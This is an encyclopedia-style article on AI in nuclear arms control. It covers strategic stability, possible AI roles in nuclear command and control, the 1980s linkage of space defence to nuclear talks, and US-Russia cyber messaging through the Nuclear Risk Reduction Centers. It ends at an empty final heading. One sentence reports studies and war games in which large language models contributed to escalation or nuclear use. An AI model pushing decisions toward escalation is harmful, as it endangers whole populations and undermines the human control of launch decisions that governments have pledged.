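# AI in nuclear arms control and strategic stability talks

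## How nuclear stability talks work and where AI enters them

Nuclear stability talks are meetings in which officials of nuclear-armed states discuss how to avoid nuclear war and limit the build-up of weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states, and these five meet as a group in the P5 process. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside the treaty. Much of the more substantial negotiation has been bilateral, especially between Washington and Moscow.

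In Track 1 nuclear stability talks, serving officials speak for their governments. In Track 2 talks, academics and retired officials meet and brief their governments informally. Track 1.5 talks include both groups. A round of talks can produce a treaty, a smaller arrangement, a sentence in a communiqué, or only a better idea of what the other side fears. Since 2021, governments have begun to raise artificial intelligence in these meetings, and several have declared that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

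### Strategic stability

The goal of such talks is usually called strategic stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines it in two parts. Crisis stability means that no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms-race stability means that none has an incentive to enlarge its nuclear force.

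In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each have 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile, and it takes two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If A strikes first with all its missiles, it destroys 50 silos and has nothing left, while B still has 50 missiles. Striking first is therefore a bad move for either side. If each missile instead carries ten warheads, 20 of A's missiles carry the 200 warheads needed to destroy all of B's silos, and A keeps 80 missiles in reserve. B could do the same to A. Crisis stability is lost because each leader has a reason to fire first in a crisis, even if neither wants a war.

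Suppose B then moves its missiles onto trucks and hides them in forests. A can't find the missiles to target them, so B regains a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If A later buys satellites and software that find two out of every three trucks, B needs 300 trucks to keep 100 safe. A counts 300 trucks and starts building too. The two countries are now in an arms race, even though B may feel secure enough at every stage not to shoot first.

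A country that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can also launch them on warning, before the incoming warheads land. Su and colleagues write that fear of falling behind in AI could encourage this posture, among others. Launching on warning leaves a leader minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a war.

### What different agreements bind a state to

An arms control treaty sets limits on weapons or their use that are binding under international law, and it usually includes some way to check compliance. The older nuclear limits were suited to checking because states could use satellites to watch a rival build silos and submarines or test missiles, as *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, points out. A state can leave a treaty, but normally it must give notice and say why.

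Risk-reduction measures commit states to steps meant to keep accidents and misreadings from leading to nuclear use, such as keeping a hotline open or announcing missile tests in advance, without limiting their arsenals. Not all of these measures are legally binding. Some launch-notification agreements are, while others are looser understandings.

A confidence-building measure usually commits a state to less. The state volunteers to make its conduct easier to understand, for example by inviting observers to an exercise or briefing a rival on its doctrine, and it can stop without breaking any law. There is usually no enforcement.

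A political declaration states what a government intends or believes. Breaking it damages the government's reputation and may lead the other side to drop its own promise, but it doesn't violate a legal obligation. The human-control pledges are political declarations. The best known is the November 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, describes that statement as nonbinding. A later government may or may not repeat it.

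### From sensor to launch

The promises concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, networks, people and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. NC3 has to guarantee that weapons always work on a valid order and never without one. The American system has more than 200 separate programmes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a workshop of 30 specialists. The term's meaning is unsettled, and Su and colleagues note that in China it refers mainly to software for command-and-control systems.

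Whether NC3 already uses AI depends partly on what counts as AI. The Federation's workshop counted rule-based software as AI, meaning software in which programmers write each if-then instruction. By that definition, the United States already uses AI to combine early-warning data from several command centres. The Federation thinks Washington is probably also exploring machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data, but finds the public evidence on generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, unclear. Shanahan sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3 or formal decision procedures. The two accounts are mostly consistent if Shanahan means machine learning, as seems most likely, although the Federation also writes that American commands have used narrow AI tools on early-warning data for years. The public record, here and in what follows, is thin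 and mostly American.

The warning chain begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars that then track the object. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, describes these systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what they show. AI could compare a heat signature with those of known missiles, or detect that a strange reading comes from a broken sensor. The documented work is modest. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

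In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, requested bids for a larger plan, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The unit wants software that combines radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software should attach a confidence score to each alert and send alerts to analysts or directly into automated workflows. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the request to the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where operators must decide quickly which incoming objects to use scarce interceptors on. The request concerns missile threats in general, and it is a plausible inference that the software's output would one day feed nuclear warning.

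The next stage is assessment, the judgement whether an attack is really under way. AI could help by resolving conflicting signals faster, but past false alarms give reasons for caution. In November 1979 a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer and produced a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have called it a real attack, because a good training tape contains exactly the data a real attack would produce. Someone had to look outside the data to recognise the error. In 1983 a malfunction in the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system also showed American missiles that did not exist. Machine learning also needs examples, and there have been too few nuclear crises to supply them. Planners worry about missing a real attack as well, and Su and colleagues describe how fear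 of missing a stealthy strike pushes states towards more automation. Apart from the rule-based data fusion that the Federation describes, the public record shows no AI system making this judgement in a nuclear force.

Specialists worry most about AI's role in advising the leader. Military staff prepare war plans ahead of time and offer the leader options in a crisis. AI could draft options, predict an adversary's response or summarise intelligence, and advocates hope it would give a president more time. The Federation's participants feared that fast machine analysis would instead encourage fast decisions. They also raised the problem of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Su and colleagues report that several studies and war games have found that large language models can contribute to escalation or nuclear use.

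The evidence here is mostly statements of intent. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. In 2026 his successor, Adm. Richard Correll, listed NC3 modernisation and AI integration among the Pentagon's current efforts, Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reports, but that does not establish that AI is being integrated into NC3. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They added that the military had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations against Iran.

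That conventional use may also affect nuclear decisions. Shanahan worries mainly about an indirect route, in which a language model helps write an intelligence assessment, the assessment feeds a nuclear briefing, and nobody in the room knows a model was involved. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further and argues that AI is entering "left of launch" work, meaning efforts to predict or prevent an enemy launch. Its evidence from contracts and commanders' statements is suggestive, but the conclusion is a journalist's interpretation, and no government has confirmed that it describes nuclear practice.

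The decision to launch belongs to the national leader. In no known system does the leader fire the missiles directly; the order passes down a human chain of command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* slightly overstates the case in claiming that no serious proposal has emerged to let a computer decide to launch. The Federation cites a 2024 essay by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*, as an example of analysts pressing for more reliance on automation and even for delegation. The title alludes to Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a Soviet system intended to let retaliation go ahead if an attack had killed the leadership. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, cites Perimeter in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* as a sign that the issue is not new. No public evidence shows a state using AI at this step, and the governments that have made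 pledges have all ruled it out.

The people who receive an order must then authenticate it, which means establishing that it is genuine. AI could help them verify identities and signals, but it could also help an enemy deceive them. Shanahan expects adversaries to try fabricated audio and video of leaders in a crisis. In the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities or the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. Because this is domestic law, other states have no claim if Washington changes it. The closest to a documented use of AI here is cybersecurity for NC3 networks, which Scharre and Depp mention as an area of continuing progress.

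Transmission requires links that survive an attack. AI could in principle keep messages moving when an enemy is jamming or destroying networks, and the Federation notes that Cotton saw potential in it for secure communications. The reported work, however, is on radios. Defense Daily's *Air Force Explores Digital HF For Sentinel* reports that the US Air Force is exploring digital high-frequency radio for its future Sentinel missile, possibly between 2031 and 2033. Strategic Command has also invited companies and universities into an alliance on NC3 technology, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. AI firms could become involved through that alliance, but this is a guess.

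Execution is the launch and flight of the weapon. Before a conflict, AI could work out better flight paths for cruise missiles and predict which parts will fail. Maintenance has the most concrete evidence and the lowest stakes. Upkeep data on the US Air Force's ageing Minuteman III missiles is now spread across 60 disconnected systems, and the Air Force wants an AI interface for it, according to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*. The Federation's participants largely agreed that such uses, none of which involve the launch sequence, carry little risk.

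The Federation found that in mid-2025 the United States had no agreed guidance for judging proposals to put AI into NC3, and that much of the system was too old to run it. Participants saw a chance to agree on guidance before newer equipment arrived. They had little public information about China, but observed that Beijing and Washington each assume the other is pursuing nuclear AI. Even if neither has built such software, a government that believes its rival has linked launch to early warning may adopt a more dangerous posture itself. Stability talks exist to correct this sort of misreading.

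### Other routes, and the question for diplomacy

AI can also affect nuclear stability from outside NC3. Better sensors and analysis could find the submarines and mobile launchers on which retaliation depends. Cyber operations that use AI could disrupt or corrupt an adversary's NC3. AI could speed up a conventional war until one side believes a nuclear strike is coming, for instance after an attack on satellites that serve both its conventional and nuclear forces.

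Discussing AI within nuclear talks has some practical advantages. The officials know each other, they understand the danger, and they already have a principle to build on. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must now turn that principle into operational safeguards. Participants in the Federation's workshop thought discussing AI might help start work on arms control or risk reduction with other countries.

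The same workshop raised the possibility that Xi might welcome talks on AI because they let China engage internationally without limiting its nuclear build-up. American nuclear officials were reluctant to take on AI, and Vaddi recalls a general attitude that they already had plenty of problems and saw no reason to add another. AI talks that depend on nuclear diplomacy may also stall whenever nuclear diplomacy does, so it is unclear whether a nuclear agenda helps AI diplomacy or holds it back.

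## Outer space on the nuclear agenda, from 1985 to 2026

Long before AI, nuclear negotiators had to deal with another new technology, missile defence in outer space. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against ballistic missiles, including weapons that would operate from orbit. Newspapers called it Star Wars. The Soviet Union wanted to stop the programme, and for years refused to cut its own missiles unless Washington accepted limits on SDI.

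Both governments had a hand in joining the two subjects. Moscow proposed talks on space arms in June 1984, and Washington wanted offensive nuclear arms included, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Geneva Talks*. Reagan's instructions to his secretary of state, George Shultz, the following January were to avoid a "space only" forum, protect SDI, and keep strategic and intermediate-range missiles as separate issues. Shultz then met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva. Their joint statement promised talks on space and nuclear arms "with all the questions considered and resolved in their interrelationship", in the text that the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces. (The office publishes the State Department's diplomatic record.)

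The two men already disagreed about what this meant. According to the Reagan Library's record of their talks, Gromyko wanted no agreement in one area to become final until agreements in all three were complete, though he allowed some exceptions. Shultz accepted that the issues were related but wanted to seek agreement in each area.

The Nuclear and Space Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985. Two weeks later, three groups began work. The first dealt with strategic arms, the long-range missiles and bombers that could strike each other's homeland. The second dealt with intermediate-range missiles, mainly those in and around Europe, and the third with defence and space. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Open 3-Way Arms Talks*, the Americans still insisted that trouble in one group should not delay the others.

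### Why Moscow wanted the tie

The Soviet worry follows from the earlier example of countries A and B. Suppose A has a shield that can stop about 20 missiles. It is nearly useless against B's full force of 100. But if A strikes first and leaves B with only 20, the shield might stop all of them, and a first strike starts to look possible. Cutting missiles makes B more vulnerable, because the shield would have fewer of them to stop.

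Viktor Chebrikov, head of the KGB, told the Politburo in October 1986 that whoever dominates space can deliver the first strike, though he may have been relaying a Chinese argument. Yegor Ligachev, another member, thought the Americans hoped to use SDI to neutralise what Moscow had built over 20 or 30 years. Both remarks are in *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), a declassified record published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

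The United States had made this argument two decades earlier. When it first proposed limiting missile defences in the 1960s, Soviet officials held that defence was moral and offence immoral, according to a history published by the PIR Center (2024), a Russian research group. Moscow later accepted the American position, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 tightly restricted missile defences on both sides. By 1985 the Soviet Union was defending the treaty against the United States, which had first proposed such limits. After his first summit with Reagan, in November that year, Gorbachev said he would not reduce offensive weapons until Washington dropped SDI. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that he also offered to open Soviet space laboratories to inspection if it did.

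### Reykjavik

The leaders met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev proposed halving strategic arms and eliminating both countries' longer-range intermediate missiles in Europe. In return, he wanted both sides to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to laboratories, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the summit.

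Reagan came a long way towards this. According to the Soviet record in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), his last proposal accepted the ten years. It would have halved strategic weapons by 1991 and eliminated all offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, after which either side could deploy defences. Minutes later Reagan asked about eliminating every nuclear explosive device, and Gorbachev said they could do that.

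Gorbachev then returned to the issue of laboratories. The American text allowed whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permitted, but the two sides read the treaty differently. Gorbachev said he couldn't dismantle missiles while the United States tested a shield in space and prepared to deploy it. Reagan replied that some experiments had to take place outside a laboratory, and that giving way would hurt him badly at home. Gorbachev said people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed. Reagan asked him, as a personal favour, to yield on the single word "laboratory". Gorbachev refused, and the summit ended.

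The two sides never settled whether the Soviet demand enforced the ABM Treaty or rewrote it. Shultz told reporters that Moscow wanted to change the treaty and effectively kill SDI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan ‘Magnificent’ but Talks Left U.S. Disappointed*. In the American notes of the last exchange, held by the National Security Archive, Gorbachev denied trying to bury SDI. The practical difference between these accounts is probably small, because confining SDI to the laboratory for ten years would have preserved it as a research programme but made it very hard to show that a space-based shield worked.

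The link did stop a deal that weekend, but much of the deal was poorly worked out. The leaders spent part of the last session confused over whether they were abolishing ballistic missiles or all strategic weapons, and they agreed in a few sentences to abolish all nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that either country's military would have accepted this. The part on intermediate-range missiles was much closer to a treaty.

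### Untying the package

Two days after the summit, Ligachev told the Politburo he had considered separating intermediate-range missiles from the package but had dropped the idea because Europe would "slip away". He presumably meant that Moscow would lose influence over European opinion. Gorbachev wanted "only the package", arguing that proposals this far-reaching needed complete guarantees of security, which only agreement on all of them would provide.

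That position lasted four and a half months. On 26 February 1987, according to another Politburo record at the National Security Archive, Ligachev argued that cutting the missiles at once would win over public opinion without weakening Soviet defences. On 28 February, Moscow proposed a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles in Europe "without delay". Its statement, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987), still made cuts in strategic arms conditional on keeping weapons out of space.

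Gorbachev could negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) because removing them helped the Soviet Union whatever happened to SDI. He told The Moscow Times (2012) that American Pershing II missiles in Europe could reach Moscow in five minutes, and he compared them to a gun held to the head. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. To reach the agreement, Moscow made further concessions, including eliminating its new Oka missiles (National Security Archive, 2019).

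Talks on strategic arms took longer. In September 1987 Soviet negotiators suggested that strategic cuts should lapse automatically if either side began deploying defences in space. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Shift on ‘Star Wars’ Tests Indicated* described this as a retreat from trying to stop SDI at the testing stage, though its sources found the wording imprecise. After the December summit Reagan suggested that the Soviets had eased their position on SDI, but Shultz said he didn't "sense any particular delinkage" (The Harvard Crimson, 1987).

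The larger change came in September 1989, when Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze met Secretary of State James Baker in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Baker asked whether the link between missile defence and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) was gone, and Shevardnadze said it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty*. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year* reports him as saying that his government would sign and ratify START without a space agreement, but that both sides still had to observe the ABM Treaty.

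Even those present were unsure how much Moscow had conceded. Shevardnadze also said that each side could leave START if the other violated the ABM Treaty. Nguyen (1989) observed in *A Potential Soviet Compromise on Ballistic Missile Defense*, an analysis for the Center for Naval Analyses, that many had discounted the concession for this reason. But a senior American official insisted that American conduct on missile defence was no longer an "escape clause", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Disagreement Seen on Soviet Concession*.

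Washington then nearly linked START to space weapons itself. In October 1990 its chief negotiator, Richard Burt, worried that the United States might demand explicit Soviet consent to testing weapons in orbit. Burt (1990), in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, called this "reverse linkage", because it would delay START until the Soviets accepted the American reading of the ABM Treaty. President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991, and it entered into force in December 1994.

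The defence and space group never produced a treaty. By about 1990 the United States wanted a deal there allowing both sides to deploy defences, according to Spring's *The Defense and Space Talks*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, which favoured missile defence. The group was still meeting in October 1991, when Gorbachev said he was willing to consider such proposals, the foundation's *Removing the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* reported. The Soviet Union was gone by the end of the year. Space had its own group in the most important arms talks of the period for more than six years, but the agreements came from the other two groups. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a place on the nuclear agenda will by itself lead to an agreement on AI.

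### Did the tie delay cuts or make them possible?

The evidence that linking nuclear cuts to space weapons delayed agreement is strongest for intermediate-range missiles. Moscow said in February 1987 that it had "effectively" a finished accord from Reykjavik, and the two sides signed a treaty less than ten months after Moscow dropped the link. The American negotiator Max Kampelman complained in December 1986 that Moscow was holding these cuts "hostage" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Sees Limited Progress on Arms*). The link probably delayed the treaty by at least the four and a half months it remained in place after Reykjavik. Reagan's account suggests a longer delay, since he said in March 1987 that he and Gorbachev had agreed as early as 1985 to seek a separate deal (Reagan Library, 1987).

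The case is weaker for START. The link to space may well have prevented a treaty under Reagan, but START was not signed until 22 months after the link was dropped. After Jackson Hole, the national security adviser Brent Scowcroft had hoped to finish by mid-1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talks Aim for Pre-Summit Arms Accord*. Mobile missiles, sea-launched cruise missiles and verification were all unresolved in 1989, and the Bush administration had spent its first months on a policy review before talks resumed that June, as the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its START volume recounts. The final three disputes were about monitoring missile test flights, new types of missile and the number of warheads each missile could carry, rather than space, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Still Stalemated on Arms* (1991) reported.

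Moscow's insistence on tying nuclear cuts to limits on SDI won it an offer but no signed agreement. Reagan's promise at Reykjavik to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years was a real concession, and some of his advisers would have gone further. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, says that Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, suggested giving up parts of SDI for a lasting nuclear treaty, and that the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, grew suspicious of him for it. White House talking points after Reykjavik claimed that SDI had given Washington leverage by bringing Moscow back to the table and making it discuss deep cuts. They were written to sell SDI, but the Soviet minutes do show that Soviet leaders took the programme very seriously.

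In the end, SDI weakened mostly because of American politics. Congress kept cutting its budget, and by 1989 the administration had reduced Reagan's nationwide shield to a plan for a limited defence against accidental launches. That probably made it easier for the Soviets to give up the tie, although American officials at Jackson Hole offered only "Ask the Soviets" as an explanation for the move.

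Reassurance is the more convincing argument for tying space to nuclear arms talks, at least for strategic arms. Moscow had reason to want some protection against a US missile shield while it cut the missiles meant to overwhelm one. But it didn't need a new space agreement for this. It accepted START with the ABM Treaty still in force and stated that it could leave START if Washington broke the ABM Treaty, which gave it much of the same protection without holding up the talks. A state that fears a rival's lead in military AI could similarly sign a nuclear agreement and reserve the right to leave if the rival crosses a stated line, though a violation would be harder to detect than a weapons test in space.

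### After the ABM Treaty

The link between missile defence and nuclear cuts outlasted the Soviet Union. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002, and a day later Russia withdrew from START II, a 1993 follow-on treaty (Acronym Institute, *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II*, 2002). START II had never entered into force, so Russia gave up little by withdrawing.

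Russia and China also tried to address space weapons separately from nuclear arms, but they and the United States still disagreed over what to ban. In 2008 they brought a draft treaty against placing weapons in space to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. The United States objected that the draft had no way of checking compliance and left out missiles fired at satellites from the ground, which China had already tested. The Conference works by consensus and has never begun negotiating the text.

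American and Russian officials discussed space again in July 2020 at a space security exchange in Vienna, before their 2021 working groups. That month, the United States accused Russia of testing an anti-satellite weapon in orbit. The two sides could raise such complaints directly at the meeting, but they agreed to no limits.

Since 2024, American officials have said that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Moscow denies. A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable satellites belonging to many countries, possibly including Russia's own. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit, so the dispute is about whether Russia intends to comply. The UN Security Council took up the matter in 2024 but failed to adopt a resolution.

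New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. The United States is planning another missile shield, Golden Dome, with interceptors in space. Russia and China object to it for much the same reasons Gorbachev objected to SDI.

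## Cyber operations on the nuclear agenda, from 2011 to 2022

In June 2013, Washington and Moscow agreed to ask each other about cyberattacks over a message link they had built in the 1980s for news of missile launches. They wanted to avoid misreading each other's intentions. If Russian hackers got into the network behind an American early-warning radar merely to spy on it, American officers might think Russia was preparing to blind them before a strike. Unlike with space weapons, neither government made missile cuts depend on a deal about hacking. Christopher Painter, formerly the State Department's senior cyber diplomat, thinks most parallels between cyber and nuclear war are exaggerated. He still wants governments to borrow from nuclear risk reduction, according to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear security.

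### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The link connects two offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The idea came from a working group under US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, which proposed in 1983 that the superpowers keep a 24-hour watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. The group also wanted the centres to host discussions of nuclear doctrine, but the two governments agreed to a narrower role. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of trimming the plan to limit Congress's influence, but CIA reports from the time describe Soviet negotiators insisting on a strictly nuclear role, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). Rose Gottemoeller is a former US under secretary of state for arms control.

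The dispute over SDI did not delay the centres. Reagan and Gorbachev failed to agree on missiles at Reykjavik, but they agreed to start formal negotiations on the centres. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement on 15 September 1987, almost three months before the INF Treaty was signed. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence.

At first the centres carried notices of missile launches under two agreements from the 1970s. The State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* allows the parties to add other types of notice if both agree, and either party to send other messages as a display of good will. It has no end date, and a party must give 12 months' notice to leave. The department's commentary says that the centres have no crisis-management role and that their link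 is separate from the hotline, which is for heads of government.

When the US military is about to test a long-range missile, the responsible agency drafts a notice in a format that both countries have agreed. An officer at the American centre checks it against the treaty, other staff review it, and the centre sends it in English within a set time. The Russians translate it themselves. When a Russian notice arrives, an American officer translates it and distributes it to the agencies that need it. If it is urgent, the officer phones the military and intelligence services first. Staff can exchange these notices without getting a minister on the phone. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* explains that the fixed wording even lets computers translate some notices.

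Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two episodes to show how useful the centres can be. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert while the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centres to tell the Russians about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia". In 1995 Norway told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch of a research rocket, but for unknown reasons the news never reached the crews watching for missiles. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That is plausible, since the centre is inside the defence ministry, but they concede there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an escalation.

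### The measures of June 2013

Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced the cyber measures on 17 June 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three ways for the two governments to communicate, depending on how serious the problem is.

If an American power company found malware that seemed to come from servers in Russia, the two countries' computer emergency teams, which help defend important networks, would exchange technical details so that both could block it. If the malware became a national concern, Washington could send a formal inquiry through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. If the incident threatened to become a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could call the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a new secure voice line that the two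 governments planned to add to the existing hotline system.

The White House said it was reusing the centres because they had staff on duty around the clock in both capitals. It probably also helped that the 1987 agreement already allowed new kinds of notice, so the governments didn't have to negotiate another institution. The link was also encrypted, and each side knew who was at the other end, which probably mattered because officials might not trust ordinary email during a hacking crisis.

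The presidents also created a joint working group on cyber threats, which first met in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. After Russia annexed Crimea a few months later, Washington suspended the group and other work under the commission, but the centres kept exchanging messages.

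### The message of October 2016

The first known use of the cyber arrangement came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. By then the US government had publicly blamed Moscow for hacking the Democratic National Committee and leaking what it stole, and state officials had found someone scanning their election systems.

The evidence clearly indicates that the message was written and sent over the link between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, although accounts differ on which line carried it. CyberScoop and a news report reposted on Election Law Blog both identify that link, and NBC Philadelphia reports that it carries emails and attachments. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which later investigated the government's response, obtained the messages from the State Department, which runs the American centre. The committee calls the line the "cyber hotline", while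 reporters wrote of a "red phone".

The leaders' hotline is a different system. It began as a teletype in 1963 and now carries email (Electrospaces, *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia*, 2016), but it has never been a telephone. According to the same blog, the separate voice line for cyber crises had probably never carried a call.

According to NBC, the American message said, "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." It also mentioned the scanning of state election systems. One intelligence official told NBC that the message was muddled because it drew no clear line and threatened no specific consequence. The two sides exchanged eight messages, four each, but the Senate Intelligence Committee considered only three of them substantive. Washington followed its first message with technical evidence. Moscow denied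 any connection and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity. The American inquiry had gone to the Russian defence ministry, whose intelligence service, the GRU, was among the suspects.

Electrospaces found the choice of channel odd, since the governments had meant it for technical information about intrusions. Susan Rice, then Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that Russia often complained that Washington was not using official channels, and that using the centres addressed this complaint without escalating. She considered the main warning already delivered, because Obama had confronted Putin in person in September. Obama had also sent Putin a written warning through the Russian ambassador on 7 October. Putin replied before Washington used the centres, and Rice recalled that he made a point of mentioning that Russia was a nuclear power.

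It is hard to tell whether the message of 31 October changed anything, because it was one of many warnings in two months. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the Russian activity "seemed to have curtailed", while Obama credited his September talk with Putin, according to DW's *Obama warned Putin over US elections* (2016). But the Senate committee identified three episodes of Russian activity after the 7 October warning, including phishing emails to Florida election officials, according to Talking Points Memo's *Senate Intel Releases Report On Obama Admin Response To Russian Interference*. On 29 December Obama imposed sanctions on nine people and organisations, including Russia's two main intelligence agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia and the U.S. Presidential Election*.

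Officials also described the message to reporters within weeks, although the 1987 agreement makes communications over the link confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. A government may answer less frankly if it expects its reply to appear in the news.

The centres have carried few cyber messages since. The American centre recorded 26 cyber notifications from 2017 to 2022, compared with almost 12,900 under New START, according to its figures published by Gottemoeller and Zhukov. The 26 include notices under a separate cyber arrangement of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, so Washington and Moscow probably exchanged fewer.

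### The record with China

The United States and China had no equivalent of the centres. In 2011 they opened a Strategic Security Dialogue, where diplomats and military officers discussed dangerous subjects, including cyber operations. The Americans hoped it would also cover nuclear weapons, missile defence and space, but China was reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces in any detail. In 2013 the two governments added a separate working group on cyber issues.

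The US-China cyber working group lasted about a year. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies to steal trade secrets. Beijing denied the charges and suspended the group. The Strategic Security Dialogue continued but never produced a public agreement on cyber operations.

The two countries did reach a cyber deal the following year, outside the strategic talks. Washington was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking, and senior officials negotiated shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2015. Obama and Xi then announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage or military operations, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. Still, it was more specific than anything the strategic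 dialogue had produced on cyber operations. Beijing had a commercial reason to make the promise and could make it without discussing its nuclear weapons.

A permanent link with Beijing like the one with Moscow would carry routine messages without constant supervision by senior officials, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Chinese government is not used to this. Yet China already has an agreement with Russia to exchange notices of missile launches, so the difficulty may have as much to do with the United States as with routine messages. War on the Rocks cites the centres as a precedent for the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026.

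### The ransomware talks

In May 2021 a criminal gang thought to operate from Russia locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, and demanded a ransom. President Joe Biden raised such attacks with Putin at their Geneva summit the next month. The White House and the Kremlin then began expert talks on ransomware, which they kept separate from the nuclear stability talks that started at the same summit.

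The ransomware talks had a narrow purpose. American officials named suspects and asked Russia to act against them. The talks produced little for months, but in January 2022 Russia's security service arrested members of REvil, another ransomware gang, and said it had acted on an American request. Russian forces were already massing near Ukraine, and some observers saw the arrests as a diplomatic gesture. Russia invaded the next month and the talks ended. In April a Russian official said Washington had closed the channel.

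Keeping the ransomware talks separate from nuclear issues probably made the arrests easier, because Moscow could act against a few criminals without conceding anything on weapons. But the separation did not protect the talks from the war, since American officials could hardly keep asking for police cooperation from a government they were trying to isolate.

### What outlasted the ruptures

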